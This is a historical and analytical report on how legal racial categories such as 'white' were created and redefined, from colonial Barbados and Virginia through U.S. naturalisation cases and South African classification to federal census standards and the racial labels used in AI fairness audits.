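Some Black people still managed to get baptized, first dozens and then hundreds, and some of them gained their freedom. By the 1690s a few free Black men were close to meeting every condition for voting, which was open to Protestant men of full age with enough land. In Bunk's *‘Whiteness’ Was Created to Keep Black People From Voting*, Katharine Gerbner, a historian of religion and slavery, quotes the law Barbados passed in response. The 1697 law gave the status of freeholder, and with it the vote, to "every white Man professing the Christian Religion" who was a subject aged twenty-one with ten acres. It let white smallholders keep the vote but denied it to Black Christians with the same ten acres. In 1709 Barbados also barred from voting or testifying anyone "whose original Extract shall be proved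 to have been from a Negro", however many generations back.

Gerbner says that colonists replaced the word "Christian" with "white", but in the 1697 law they kept both, as Virginia did with the phrase "christian white servant". Adding "white" excluded Black Christians, and keeping "Christian" meant that Jews were still excluded.

### Did people already say "white"?

People may have been using a word for decades before legislators put it in a statute. In 1670 the officials in London who oversaw the colonies asked Virginia's governor, Sir William Berkeley, how many people had died there, "both whites and blacks". He had no count of deaths, but in another answer he estimated that the colony had two thousand "black slaves" and six thousand "christian servants". The officials were using the newer word, "white", 21 years before Virginia put it in a law.

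Barbados law may have used "white" even earlier. The 1661 code, as transcribed by Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, lets a court appoint "either white man or Negroe" as executioner. But the surviving versions date from 1667, after two rounds of amendments, so the phrase may be a later addition. In 1671 George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, addressed some of the island's colonists as "you that are called white". Morgan Godwyn, a clergyman who wrote in favour of converting slaves, had to explain to readers in England that "white" was "the general name for Europeans" in Barbados. The word seems to have been in everyday use on the island by the 1670s but still unfamiliar to many people in England.

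In *Summary of the Argument of The Invention of the White Race*, Allen reports that he searched Virginia's county records at length and found no official use of "white" as a mark of status before 1691. This is good evidence of how clerks and magistrates used the word, but it is weaker evidence of what servants called each other, since servants rarely wrote anything down.

The statutes are also a poor guide to when a practice began. In 1652 a Virginian sold a girl of about ten named Jowan with "her issue", ten years before the Assembly said that slavery passed from mother to child. A new statute also did not immediately change how every court reasoned. In 1695, 28 years after the Assembly had declared baptism irrelevant, William Catilla won his freedom as "the son of a free woman" who was "baptized in the Christian faith".

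But people may have learned the new vocabulary from the laws. In 1682 the Assembly complained that its 1680 act against slave gatherings had failed because too few people knew of it. The Assembly therefore ordered ministers to read the act aloud in church twice a year. The 1705 code included a similar order, so churchgoers who stayed to listen would have heard the phrase "christian white servant" every March and September.

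### Why did the word change?

Gerbner's *Conversion and race in colonial slavery*, published in The Immanent Frame, uses the term "Protestant Supremacy" for the system in which slave owners justified slavery by religious difference and controlled baptism to preserve that difference. In her account, "Christian" could separate masters from slaves only while the slaves were unbaptised. Once some slaves had converted, owners needed a law establishing that baptism did not free them. Owners still needed a way to exclude people who were both free and Christian, and they used the category "white" to do so.

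This fits the order of events in both colonies, especially in Barbados. Her emphasis on voting works less well for Virginia. A law of June 1676 extended the vote there to all freemen (Encyclopedia Virginia, *An act enabling freemen to vote for burgesses*), and free Black men lost it much later. In January 1724, the legal adviser Richard West reported to London that a new act barred any free "Negro, Mulatto or Indian" from voting (West, in *Letter from Richard West to the Right Honorable the Lords Commissioners*). Virginia's legislators first used "white" in a law intended to prevent marriages.

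Theodore Allen thinks the reason for the change was control of labour. As late as the 1680s, no more than a quarter of Virginia's bound workers were African American, a share that matches Berkeley's estimate for 1670. Europeans and Africans ran away together, and the Assembly tried to deter this with penalties. Under an act of 1662, an English servant who fled with slaves had to make up the slaves' lost time as well as his own. If a slave died or disappeared, the servants owed that slave's master 4,500 pounds of tobacco or four years' work. Planters had few people to rely on against an uprising, because many small farmers were poor and in debt.

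In 1676 Nathaniel Bacon, a newcomer from the English gentry, raised an armed force to fight the Indians, then turned it against the governor and burned the capital. Historians who favour the labour explanation see this rebellion as the turning point. In Allen's account, the planters secured the loyalty of poor Europeans by giving them privileges over every Black person, free or enslaved, and the "white race" was the resulting alliance between rich and poor.

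In *American Slavery, American Freedom*, Edmund Morgan puts more weight on the supply of workers. As the Rutgers University notes summarise his argument, planters who had slaves no longer needed to exploit poor Europeans so harshly, and Europeans of every income could think of themselves as equals because none of them was a slave. According to the notes, a servant cost about ten pounds for perhaps seven years' work, while a slave cost twenty pounds or more for life. In the early decades many newcomers died within five years, so paying for a lifetime of work was risky. By the 1690s people were living longer, and fewer English workers wanted to come.

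The 1705 code supports the labour explanation, because only white Christian servants could claim forty shillings if their master whipped them naked. But Bacon's Rebellion can't explain everything. Virginia passed its laws on mothers, baptism and Christian servants between 1662 and 1670, before Bacon arrived, and Barbados adopted a white franchise without a similar rebellion.

Winthrop Jordan, in *White Over Black*, looked further back. He called the enslavement of Africans an "unthinking decision" that grew out of prejudice against them, relying partly on a 1640 case in which three servants had run away together to Maryland. The court ordered thirty lashes for each. It gave Victor, a Dutchman, and James Gregory, a Scot, four extra years of service, but sentenced John Punch, "being a negro", to serve for life. Other early records also suggest prejudice. In 1630 a court had Hugh Davis whipped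 for "defiling his body in lying with a negro", and in 1640 the Assembly required all persons "except negroes" to have arms.

Allen explains Punch's sentence differently. He argues that the judges had two reasons to spare the Europeans that didn't apply to an African. England needed good relations with Scotland and Holland, and English law did not let Christians enslave other Christians. He also notes that English courts in medieval Ireland needed no difference in skin colour to deny even free Irish people the protection of the law and to use the Latin for "Irishman" as a legal term for an unfree person.

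Allen's reply weakens the claim that prejudice about colour was the root cause, but it doesn't remove the evidence that prejudice existed by 1640. Jordan's account has a problem with timing, because if the colonists despised Africans from the start, their contempt can't by itself explain why legislators used "Christian" alone in 1670 but added "white" in 1705. Gerbner better explains why "Christian" was no longer enough, while Allen and Morgan better explain why Virginia's legislators attached benefits for servants to "white".

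These accounts concentrate on the seventeenth century, but Hunt (2021) argues in *In Search of a Color Line* that a definite legal concept of race took more than a hundred years to form and appeared only near the middle third of the eighteenth. He read Virginia's colonial laws and found that the English legislators "had to learn they were the White component of a color line". The mixed wording of 1705 fits this late date, as does the change in how the marriage laws treated Indians. Some of the disagreement is about what to count, since a word can appear in one act long before legislators use it consistently. A child bound to thirty years of service under the 1691 act would have finished the term before the period in which Hunt finds a settled line between black and white.

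## Why did the definitions change, and what would that predict?

After legislators wrote words such as "negro", "Indian" and "white" into statutes, judges and clerks had to decide which word applied to a given person. They could change who counted as white without amending the statute, by accepting a different kind of evidence or by deciding which side had to produce it.

### Who had to prove it in Virginia

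Holden Hudgins had treated Jackey Wright and her children as slaves for many years when he tried to sell some of the family. Wright asked a Virginia court to stop the sale, saying they were free because they descended from an Indian woman, Butterwood Nan. The judge, George Wythe, thought they looked Indian and ruled for them. He added that freedom is everyone's birthright, so anybody who claims to own another person must always prove it.

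In 1806 Virginia's highest court also freed the Wrights, but it rejected Wythe's general rule. Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint parts of the opinions in *Hudgins v. Wright*. Judge Tucker imagined three people claimed as slaves, with only a bill of sale as evidence. None can prove anything about their origins. One is black or mulatto, with "a flat nose and woolly head", one is copper-coloured with long straight hair, and one is fair with a Roman nose. Tucker wrote that the judge "must judge from his own view". Under Tucker's rule, the judge must free the Indian and the white person, but must return the black or mulatto person to the claimant unless somebody stands surety that proof of descent from a free woman will follow.

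None of the three has any evidence, so the burden of proof alone decides each case. Tucker could have drawn the line elsewhere, as another judge of the period did. That judge accepted the presumption of slavery for people who looked black but not for people of mixed descent, because they were as likely to have had a free mother as an enslaved one.

Looks had not always mattered so much for Indians, and *Making Indians "White"* (Ablavsky, 2011) traces how the test changed. In the colonial period, whether an Indian's descendants were free depended on their mother's legal status. In 1772 Virginia's highest court decided that the slave code of 1705 had ended Indian slavery, although Virginians had gone on holding Indian slaves long afterward. Descendants then had to show when their ancestor became a slave. Tucker did not ask for a date, because it was enough for him that the Wrights looked Indian.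 His colleague Judge Roane checked the dates, but he too thought that a judge could tell the races apart by "mere inspection".

Ablavsky argues that these rulings strengthened slavery by tying it to blackness alone. Indian slavery mattered little to the economy by the time of the Revolution, while the number of African slaves nearly doubled between 1775 and 1800. In a 1787 case, a slaveholder's lawyer had warned that putting the burden of proof on owners would bring "almost universal Emancipation", which Tucker's rule avoided. Ablavsky doesn't think the judges consciously planned this, and Tucker had himself outlined a scheme for gradual abolition. Some owners also lost heavily, since proof about a single ancestor could free dozens of people without compensation.

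### Virginia's fractions of ancestry

Virginia's legislators kept changing how much ancestry it took to put a person in a category.

| Year | African ancestry that made a person "mulatto" or "colored" | Indian ancestry that made a person "Indian" |
|---|---|---|
| 1705 | One-eighth | Not defined; an Indian's child was a "mulatto" |
| 1785 | One-quarter | Not defined |
| 1866 | One-quarter | One-quarter |
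| 1910 | One-sixteenth | One-quarter |
| 1924 | One-sixteenth | One-sixteenth |
| 1930 | Any that was "ascertainable" | One-quarter |

The Virginia General Assembly loosened its definition of "mulatto" in 1785 with *An act declaring what persons shall be deemed mulattoes*. People with one Black great-grandparent and no other Black ancestors were no longer legally mulattoes. The act gives no reason for the change. The new threshold lasted until 1910, although legislators replaced the word "mulatto" with "colored" in 1866, as the Jamestown-Yorktown Foundation notes.

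Many people had meanwhile come to live as white without any change in the law. Sharfstein's *Crossing the Color Line* describes people of African descent continually assimilating into white communities between 1600 and 1860. By the 1920s this worried the Anglo-Saxon Clubs, which lobbied for racial segregation. According to an account reposted by Mixed Race Studies, members believed that the one-sixteenth rule of 1910 no longer protected white people from mixture. Their allies in government talked of ten to twenty thousand "near white" Virginians.

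The Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatsoever" of any blood but Caucasian, or with at most one-sixteenth American Indian blood and no other non-Caucasian blood. This definition did not fit the state's code, recorded in the Virginia General Assembly's *Colored Persons and Indians Defined* (1924). Under the two laws together, someone with a single Black ancestor five generations back was neither white nor "colored", and someone with exactly one Indian great-great-grandparent was both white and Indian. The Assembly's *An Act to amend and re-enact section 67* (1930) closed the gap between white and "colored" by making anyone with "ascertainable" African ancestry "colored".

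According to the Library of Virginia's note on the Virginia Health Bulletin of March 1924, legislators included the allowance for Indian ancestry to appease prominent Virginians who claimed descent from Pocahontas, the Powhatan woman who married the colonist John Rolfe.

Virginia treated other Indians less favorably. Rules that measure Indian ancestry as a fraction are now usually called "blood quantum" rules. In Virginia's version, only a person who was not "colored" could be Indian, so from 1910 somebody with fifteen Indian great-great-grandparents and one Black one was "colored". The 1930 act made an exception for members of tribes on the state's reservations. They could have some African ancestry, if it was less than one-sixteenth, and still be "tribal Indians", but they became "colored" if they moved off the reservation.

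Walter Plecker, a doctor who ran Virginia's Bureau of Vital Statistics from 1912 to 1946, was responsible for enforcing these rules. In *The New Virginia Law to Preserve Racial Integrity*, he told readers that many people who hardly looked "colored" were "not white in reality". Roane had thought in 1806 that looking at a person was enough, but Plecker was asking officials to trust documents over what they saw. Mahoney and Kooistra find that Virginia used birth certificates to maintain the racial boundary where people's appearance didn't match the legal definition.

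The records were also poor evidence, because Plecker altered them. He circulated lists of surnames that he linked to "free negroes", and officials used them to identify people as "colored". According to the National Park Service's *The Racial Integrity Act, 1924*, the state also overwrote "Indian" with "colored" on certificates issued before 1924. Plecker knew he was going beyond the law. When he could not change the certificate of one woman listed as Indian, he admitted to an ally that he had been "doing a good deal of bluffing", in a letter quoted in Virginia Places' *The "One-Drop" Rule and Racial Identification By Whites, Blacks, and Native Americans*.

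### "White" in the Supreme Court

From 1790, only a "free white person" could be naturalised as an American citizen. Congress added people of African birth or descent in 1870. Takao Ozawa, born in Japan, applied for citizenship in Hawaii in 1914. He had studied at the University of California for nearly three years and spoke English at home. The government conceded that his character and education qualified him. His lawyers argued that Congress in 1790 had meant to exclude only Black people and American Indians.

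Justice Sutherland rejected this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ozawa v. United States* (1922). He reasoned that Congress had listed who could be naturalized, so everyone else was excluded. He also rejected skin colour as a test, because some Anglo-Saxons are darker than many people of the "brown or yellow races". He held that "white" meant a person of "what is popularly known as the Caucasian race", and that Ozawa did not qualify.

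Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923). Thind was an American military veteran born in Punjab. He could cite scholars who classed people from northern India as Caucasian, and a federal court in Oregon had already made him a citizen. Sutherland held that "Caucasian" counted only as "the common man" understood it. He pointed out that one authority recognised four races and another twenty-nine, and that one scholar classed Samoans and Maori as Caucasian. Sutherland thought this classification would astonish the average white American.

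Between *Ozawa* and *Thind*, the Court changed how much weight it gave to science. Sutherland cited "numerous scientific authorities" when they counted against Ozawa and set them aside when some of them favoured Thind. This was not a clear reversal, because *Ozawa* had already used the word "popularly" and warned of "a zone of more or less debatable ground".

Congress removed the racial bar on naturalisation in 1952. Benthall and Haynes point out that the same act created immigration quotas that counted Asians by race rather than nationality.

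### Treaties and appeals

In the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, the colonial constitution of 1854 separated Europeans from everyone else. A committee of the Dutch parliament had objected to giving native Christians equal status with Europeans, because those Christians would then have escaped the Cultivation System, under which villagers had to grow export crops for the government. Officials dropped religion as the test and used nationality or race instead.

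Diplomacy could change people's legal racial category even when their religion and ancestry stayed the same. *Equal Despite Different Entitlements?* (2024) traces one such change to a trade agreement that the Netherlands made with Japan in 1896 and 1897. After some conflict, the Dutch parliament then accepted a law that gave Japanese residents of the colony European legal status in 1899. A Japanese merchant in Java now had the same legal status as Europeans, while Ozawa, in Hawaii, would later fail to gain legal recognition as white.

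South Africa chose a looser test than Virginia's. Under the Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950), officials classified everyone as White, Coloured or Native. A White person was someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, and a Coloured person was anyone who was neither White nor Native. At first, the boards that heard appeals refused to treat descent as decisive, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable African ancestry. The South African History Archive's *An appalling "science"* lists voting, housing, jobs, schooling and pension size among the things that depended on a person's classification.

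Judges found the test hard to apply. *Appeal Ruling Holds S.A Family Is White*, a newspaper report of 1961, describes a judge who asked "What is a white person?" as he was about to inspect a family with six children. The 1951 census and the parents' marriage certificate listed the family as white, but a three-man board had decided by two votes to one that people accepted them as Coloured. The judge ruled that there was no proof of this. In a case in the South African Law Reports (1973), another court held that a man who looked "Bantu" (by then the government's word for Black Africans) could still be Coloured, and classified him that way.

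Most people who changed category gained rights by it. In 1968 officials moved 91 people from Coloured to White and 136 from Bantu to Coloured, all at their own request. They moved 38 people in the opposite direction, only four of whom had asked. These numbers are tiny for a country of many millions, so they are better evidence of which way people wanted to move than of how often anyone could.

### Four predictions

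These cases and the earlier colonial ones suggest four predictions about how categories change. The predictions are this report's inferences, not historians' findings.

If people excluded by a criterion begin to meet it, whoever controls the sorting will replace the criterion and keep sorting. Conversos met the religious test before Toledo asked about their ancestors, baptised Africans met it before Virginia's legislators added "white", and Thind met the test of being Caucasian. This does not always happen. Virginia's courts freed the Wrights without inventing a new ground for enslaving them.

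Category boundaries will move where rights or money are at stake. Virginia assigned children of enslaved mothers their mothers' status, which gave owners more slaves, and the Dutch parliament kept native Christians growing export crops. This is the least surprising prediction, since few people fight over a label with no consequences. But it can mislead, because in the Mexican parish of Encarnación the number of people recorded as mulatto kept falling after tribute had ended.

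One prediction is that the evidence easiest to record will become the definition. Plecker had certificates and surnames, so he used them to decide who was "colored", whatever the statute required. The South African family is a counterexample, because the board gave more weight to its view of their reputation than to a census entry and a marriage certificate. So is the Spanish priest whose neighbours' gossip counted for more than his baptismal records.

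Exceptions will go to people with money or influence. The Spanish Crown sold white status, Virginia made an exception for Pocahontas's descendants, and Japan could offer a trade agreement. The enslaved families who won their freedom in Virginia are a counterexample, since they had neither wealth nor standing. They did have lawyers, including George Mason, who argued the 1772 case and later became famous for his part in the Bill of Rights.

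For group labels in AI, the predictions come down to things that somebody could check:

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria get replaced | More members of a group pass a model's test, the developers change the test or the grouping, and the old gap returns | The developers leave the test alone and the gap stays closed |
| Lines move where rights or costs are at stake | Group labels change more often in lending or hiring data than in data nobody acts on, and the changes help whoever would have had to pay | Labels change equally often in both, or only when a national census form changes |
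| Easy evidence becomes the definition | Auditors treat race guessed from a surname as a person's race even when they could ask | Auditors switch to self-reports when they can and publish how often the guesses were wrong |
| Exceptions go to the influential | Groups with lobbyists get a separate label or an exemption before poorer groups of similar size | New labels go to the groups with the highest error rates, whatever their influence |

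The prediction about replacement needs the most care, because a model may use hundreds of inputs and anyone who searches long enough will find one that looks like a substitute for the old criterion. A fair test would set in advance how soon the replacement must appear and how closely its effects must match those of the old criterion.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article that opens with Thind's case, argues that programmers now do work judges once did, deciding by intuition which facts about a person count as racial, and that the law seldom makes programmers explain why. The article supports this with court opinions and examples, but it does not test whether programmers' categories later change as the judges' did.

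Colonial officials and fairness auditors also use racial labels for different purposes. Virginia's labels determined whom a person could marry, whereas an auditor records race to find out whether a lender treats Black applicants worse. Hanna and colleagues criticize how fairness researchers use racial categories, but still think that measuring race matters for showing whom a system harms. People have little reason to escape a label that does them no harm, so the colonial pattern should be weaker in audits. It could still appear, because a lender under audit has a reason to prefer groupings that make its decisions look fair.

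People can also use a record for a purpose it wasn't made for. Plecker's bureau was mainly responsible for making sure every newborn got a birth certificate, and clerks later used the same certificates to help refuse marriage licences.

Many modern labels are self-reported, which should make it harder for officials to change a person's category. Some evidence for this comes from the Second World War, when local draft boards classified some of Virginia's Indians as "colored", but federal judges held that men could state their own race. According to Virginia Places, Indians in the state avoided being put in "colored" units against their will.

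Yet self-report protects people only if nobody can overrule the answer. Under the Racial Integrity Act, Virginians signed their own registration certificates, but a false statement about race could mean a year in prison. A clerk who doubted that a couple was white could also demand proof before letting them marry. Whoever writes the form also still chooses the options, so self-report weakens predictions about how officials will classify a person much more than predictions about which categories they will offer.

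A harder problem is that historians and lawyers tend to write about categories that changed, so a collection of their cases will make change look normal. Some rules lasted a long time. In Virginia, children followed their mother's status from 1662 until slavery ended, and the colony's one-quarter rule survived for more than a century. The term "white person" remained in the naturalisation laws from 1790 to 1952. To find out how common the colonial pattern was, a researcher would have to start with a complete list, such as every racial term in Virginia's statutes, and count how many changed and who gained from the changes. A test on AI would likewise need a list of datasets drawn up before anyone knew which of their labels had changed.

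## How did government race categories become the labels in AI data?

In May 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises federal agencies' spending and paperwork, gave every agency the same list of racial and ethnic groups. The five groups were American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic, and White. OMB has revised the list twice since, and many group labels in American datasets still resemble it.

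The Office of Management and Budget's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977), usually called Directive 15, had clerical aims. Officials wanted "compatible, nonduplicated, exchangeable" data, so that they could compare figures from different agencies, count each person only once so the groups added up to the total, and pass records between agencies without translating them.

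OMB began by warning that the categories "should not be interpreted as being scientific or anthropological in nature" and should not decide who could take part in a federal programme. On paper, then, they were not legal status categories like those of Spain and Virginia. But agencies had to use them when checking compliance with civil rights law, and private employers had to use them when reporting on their workers. As a result, much of the government's evidence about discrimination would be sorted into these five groups.

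The definitions rest on different kinds of fact. An Asian or Pacific Islander was someone with origins among the original peoples of certain places. A Hispanic person was someone of "Spanish culture or origin, regardless of race". To count as American Indian, a person needed both ancestry and a continuing tie, through a tribe or a community's recognition. Tomás Romero, the man with an Opata mother in this report's opening example, would have been American Indian only if he had kept up such a tie, but Hispanic either way. The definition of Black referred to "the black racial groups of Africa", so a reader had to know already who was Black to apply it.

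Each person could be counted only once, so OMB needed a rule for people of mixed descent. It chose the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". This tested reputation, as South Africa's boards were doing at the time. OMB also let an agency ask for an exemption where "the primary reporter" could not reasonably determine a person's background, which suggests that OMB expected employers and officials to do some of the labelling themselves.

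Agencies could ask about race and Hispanic origin separately, which OMB preferred, or use a combined list in which the Black and White categories covered only people "not of Hispanic origin". They could also collect finer detail, as long as the extra categories could be grouped into the basic ones.

### Why officials changed the list in 1997 and 2024

By the early 1990s people were complaining that the categories did not fit them. The Office of Management and Budget (1994) conceded that the categories were "becoming less useful in reflecting the diversity of our Nation's population", and a committee from more than thirty agencies spent several years reviewing them. One of its principles was that nobody should read the categories as "primarily biological or genetic" (Office of Management and Budget, 1997), a slightly weaker disclaimer than the one from 1977.

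The hardest argument was over people with parents of different races. *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) describes a campaign of only a few thousand people, led mostly by white women married to Black men, who wanted a multiracial category for their children. Civil rights groups at first opposed the category because they feared it would move people out of the single-race groups and weaken the enforcement of civil rights law. But the campaigners won over Newt Gingrich and other Republicans in Congress.

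As a compromise, officials let people "mark one or more" races from the 2000 census onward, but for legal purposes the government would count anyone who marked White and one minority race as a member of that minority. About 2 percent of the population marked more than one race in 2000, so the compromise barely changed the totals. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Census Bureau when it introduced the option, later recalled "scattered grumbling" that the counting rule echoed the one-drop rule. The rules are similar, but Virginia used its version to take rights away, while the federal rule was meant to keep minorities from being undercounted in discrimination statistics.

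Classifying Hispanics posed a different problem. Jensen and Jones report in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity* that every census since 1790 has asked about race, but the question has changed at least slightly each time. The 1930 form listed "Mexican" as a race. The full census first asked a separate question about Hispanic origin in 1980, but people who answered yes still had to pick a race from a list that did not include Hispanic. Many skipped the race question or chose "some other race".

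The Census Bureau tested a single combined question on race and ethnicity in 1996, 2010 and 2015. Fewer people left it blank, and Starr and Pao report that "some other race" answers fell from 10.2 to 1.5 percent in the 2015 test. These results were a strong argument for an agency that has to tabulate the answers, and OMB adopted the combined question in 2024.

The new format also changed how people identified themselves. About half of Hispanics identified as white alone on the old pair of questions, but only 19 percent did on the combined question, where about 70 percent marked only Hispanic. The "white" and "Hispanic" applicants used to test a classifier could therefore be rather different populations depending on which form the data came from.

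The 2024 list also has a Middle Eastern or North African category. Until then, the standard counted people from those regions as White, so most older data doesn't distinguish Egyptian Americans from Norwegian Americans unless the collectors recorded more detail than the standard required.

| Person | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of Egyptian descent | White | White | Middle Eastern or North African |
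| Man from Samoa | Asian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
| Child of a Black and a white parent | One race, by community recognition | Can mark both | Can mark both |
| Mexican American who considers "Mexican" his race | Hispanic, often with a separate race question | Hispanic, usually with a separate race question | Hispanic alone is a complete answer |

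The Census Bureau (2024) planned to use the combined question in the 2030 census and in the American Community Survey, its large annual survey.

### From the form to the dataset

Researchers who test a model for fairness rarely ask people their race. They take the labels from a dataset that someone else made for another purpose.

The lending study described earlier could easily merge mortgage lenders' detailed codes into five groups because the codes fit inside the basic federal groups, as Directive 15 required of any finer detail. The study's rule for Hispanic applicants also matches how OMB's combined 1977 list worked.

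In court data, by contrast, there may be no detail to recover. ProPublica's 2016 test of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, used a Florida sheriff's labels, which record race in a single field. That field lists "Hispanic" as an alternative to "African-American" and "Caucasian", so a Black Hispanic defendant can be recorded as "Hispanic" or "African-American" but not both. The list looks a lot like OMB's combined format, but that doesn't prove where the county got it.

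ProPublica did not know how the county had assigned these labels, so anyone who reuses the file can't tell whether a deputy judged the defendant's race by appearance, asked the defendant, or copied it from an older document.

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, reviewed all 60 full papers on fairness that mentioned race at FAccT, the field's main conference, from 2018 to 2020. Of these, 24 used no racial categories beyond a passing example or a general discussion, and another 12 left the groups for users of the method to specify. The remaining 24 named specific groups, using 14 different classification schemes between them.

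Eleven of those 24 papers compared only Black and white people or close equivalents. Three compared white people with everyone else, although OMB had banned the word "nonwhite" from federal publications in 1977. Only three papers reported how they handled multiracial people. One gave them a "mixed" label, another put them under "other", and the third left them out.

Few researchers gave reasons. Thirteen of the sixty papers offered any justification for their categories. Among the 24 that named specific groups, the figure was nine. Some of the reasons had little to do with race:

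- Rodolfa and colleagues kept race and ethnicity in one field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office stored them that way.
- Friedler and colleagues reduced race to two values because some of the algorithms they were comparing could not accept more.
- Kearns and colleagues used only the percentages of white and Black residents in each community, to keep the computation manageable.
- Dwork and colleagues had no sensitive attributes at all in their data, so they used the first two-valued feature as a substitute.

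The last of these makes some sense, because someone demonstrating a new algorithm may need only two groups of any kind. It becomes a problem if a reader takes the result as evidence about race.

Researchers seem to take their racial categories from the government's list and drop some for convenience. Abdu and colleagues conclude that researchers do not defer to government standards, and no paper in the sample used the exact census scheme. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the census form combines a Hispanic question with a long list of races, many of them national groups, and hardly anyone would reproduce all that in an experiment. The broad federal groups were still common. Of the nine schemes with more than two racial categories, all included Black and white, seven included Hispanic, and five included Asian. Abdu and colleagues also acknowledge that whoever collects the data shapes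 the categories by recording some distinctions and leaving out others.

One person coded the papers, and the study covers only the first three years of one conference, FAccT. Abdu and colleagues note that FAccT has since become more self-critical, so the share of papers that explain their categories may well be higher now. They also worry that if nobody expects a justification, a company could pick the grouping that makes its system look fair.

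### How the 2020 census recoded people's answers

The census counted 9 million Americans of two or more races in 2010, or 2.9 percent of the population, and 33.8 million in 2020, or 10.2 percent. Newspapers reported a multiracial boom, although the American Community Survey had estimated the share at 3.4 percent in 2019.

The bureau had changed both the form and how it processed the answers. For the first time, people who ticked White or Black could also write in their origins, which the bureau then had to code. *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates*, by Coritz and Marks, explains that coding means assigning a number to each response, and that a code list shows how the bureau classifies each one. In 2020 a program checked up to six origins per person. If the bureau's list did not place an origin under the race the person had ticked, the program added a second race.

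In Starr and Pao's examples, a person who ticked only White and wrote "Argentina" was classified as white and "some other race", because the list did not treat any Latin American origin as white. A person who ticked Black and wrote "Dominican Republic" was also classified as multiracial. Someone who ticked White and wrote "English, German, Cherokee" was classified as white and American Indian, and white people who wrote "South Africa" were classified as white and Black.

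The bureau has not published the full answers or what the counts would have been under the old procedure, so Starr and Pao compared the American Community Survey of 2019 with that of 2021, when the bureau was using the new method there too. Few people change their identity in two years. The survey also has a separate question about ancestry, which they used as a stand-in for the origins people wrote. The number of Hispanics counted as white alone fell by around two thirds, while the number counted as white and some other race rose about eightfold.

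The multiracial count rose most among people aged 65 and over, by almost 700 percent, which also suggests that the increase came from the method. If more mixed couples were having children, or if young people were thinking about race differently, the increase should have been largest among the young.

Starr and Pao call the boom "largely a statistical illusion" but don't say exactly how much of it was illusory. The published totals allow a rough estimate. The number of Hispanics of two or more races rose by 17.3 million between the two censuses, from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, which is about 70 percent of the national increase in people of two or more races. The illusory share could be lower, because some of those 17.3 million people may have ticked two boxes themselves, or higher, because the program also recoded many people who were not Hispanic.

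A second study, *Rise of Multiracials* by Ventura and Flores, similarly found that the multiracial population is growing, but that most of the reported growth came from the new data processing. That processing doubled the multiracial share in the general population and raised it sevenfold among Hispanics. Doubling 3.4 percent gives 6.8 percent, well short of 10.2, so the two studies leave some of the gap between the survey and the census unexplained. The new write-in spaces may account for part of the remainder.

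The bureau defended the new method as reflecting "more fully and accurately" how people identify. This has some basis, since a written answer such as "Cherokee" gives the bureau information about the person. But these people had already answered by ticking a single box, and the bureau overrode that answer with a rule about which countries belong to which race. Starr and Pao describe this as a return to the days when census-takers assigned race, except that an algorithm now does it, and they think the bureau should stop. The most direct test would be to go back to the people concerned and ask which label they would accept, but nobody seems to have done so.

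### The same decisions, a different audit

Suppose a lender asks 1,000 applicants the 2020 census race question, including the part about origins. Of these, 500 tick only White and 500 tick only Black. The lender approves 330 of the white applicants and 270 of the Black applicants. The approval rate for Black applicants is then 82 percent of the rate for white applicants, which just passes the 80 percent rule of thumb.

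An auditor now codes the same answers by the bureau's method. One hundred of the white applicants wrote "Argentina", "Cuba" or another Latin American origin, so the auditor counts them as multiracial and leaves them out of a comparison between white and Black applicants. The loan decisions are the same, but the audit's result can change, depending on how the lender treated those hundred people.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Black rate as a share of white rate |
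|---|---|---|---|
| Before recoding | 330 of 500 (66%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 82% |
| After, if the lender had approved 50 of the 100 | 280 of 400 (70%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 77% |
| After, if the lender had approved 66 of the 100 | 264 of 400 (66%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 82% |
| After, if the lender had approved 80 of the 100 | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 86% |

If the lender approved white applicants with Latin American origins at a lower rate than other white applicants, recoding them out of the white group raises the white approval rate and the lender fails. If it approved them at a higher rate, the lender passes by a wider margin. The result stays the same only if the two rates were equal. The auditor may also miss the more interesting finding in the second row, that the lender approved half of the applicants with Latin American origins and 70 percent of the other white applicants.

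If a white applicant wrote "South Africa", the program would code her as white and Black, and the federal rule for civil rights work would count her as Black. Starr and Pao call this a "double switch" and expect it to cause legal trouble in drawing voting districts and setting benchmarks for discrimination cases.

The bureau's coding is probably more likely to affect a real audit through benchmarks, since a lender has no particular reason to run the bureau's program on its own files. For instance, an audit of an employer's hiring software may compare the people it selects with the local population. In New York City, the census count of Black residents fell by 84,400 between 2010 and 2020, and the city's planners attribute part of the growth in the multiracial population to the changed census form (*New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023)). Real demographic change also contributed.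 An employer that hired the same share of Black workers in both years would look somewhat better against the 2020 count than the 2010 count, partly because of the coding.

### Two proposals to stop asking

In 2026 the Trump administration moved to end two of the largest federal collections of racial data.

Since 1966, companies with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to send the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) a yearly form that counts their staff by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026, the commission voted two to one to abolish the requirement. The agency argued that the data were "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" and not worth the burden on employers (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, also said that counting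 workers by race may encourage employers to discriminate, by which she meant hiring or promoting people to diversify.

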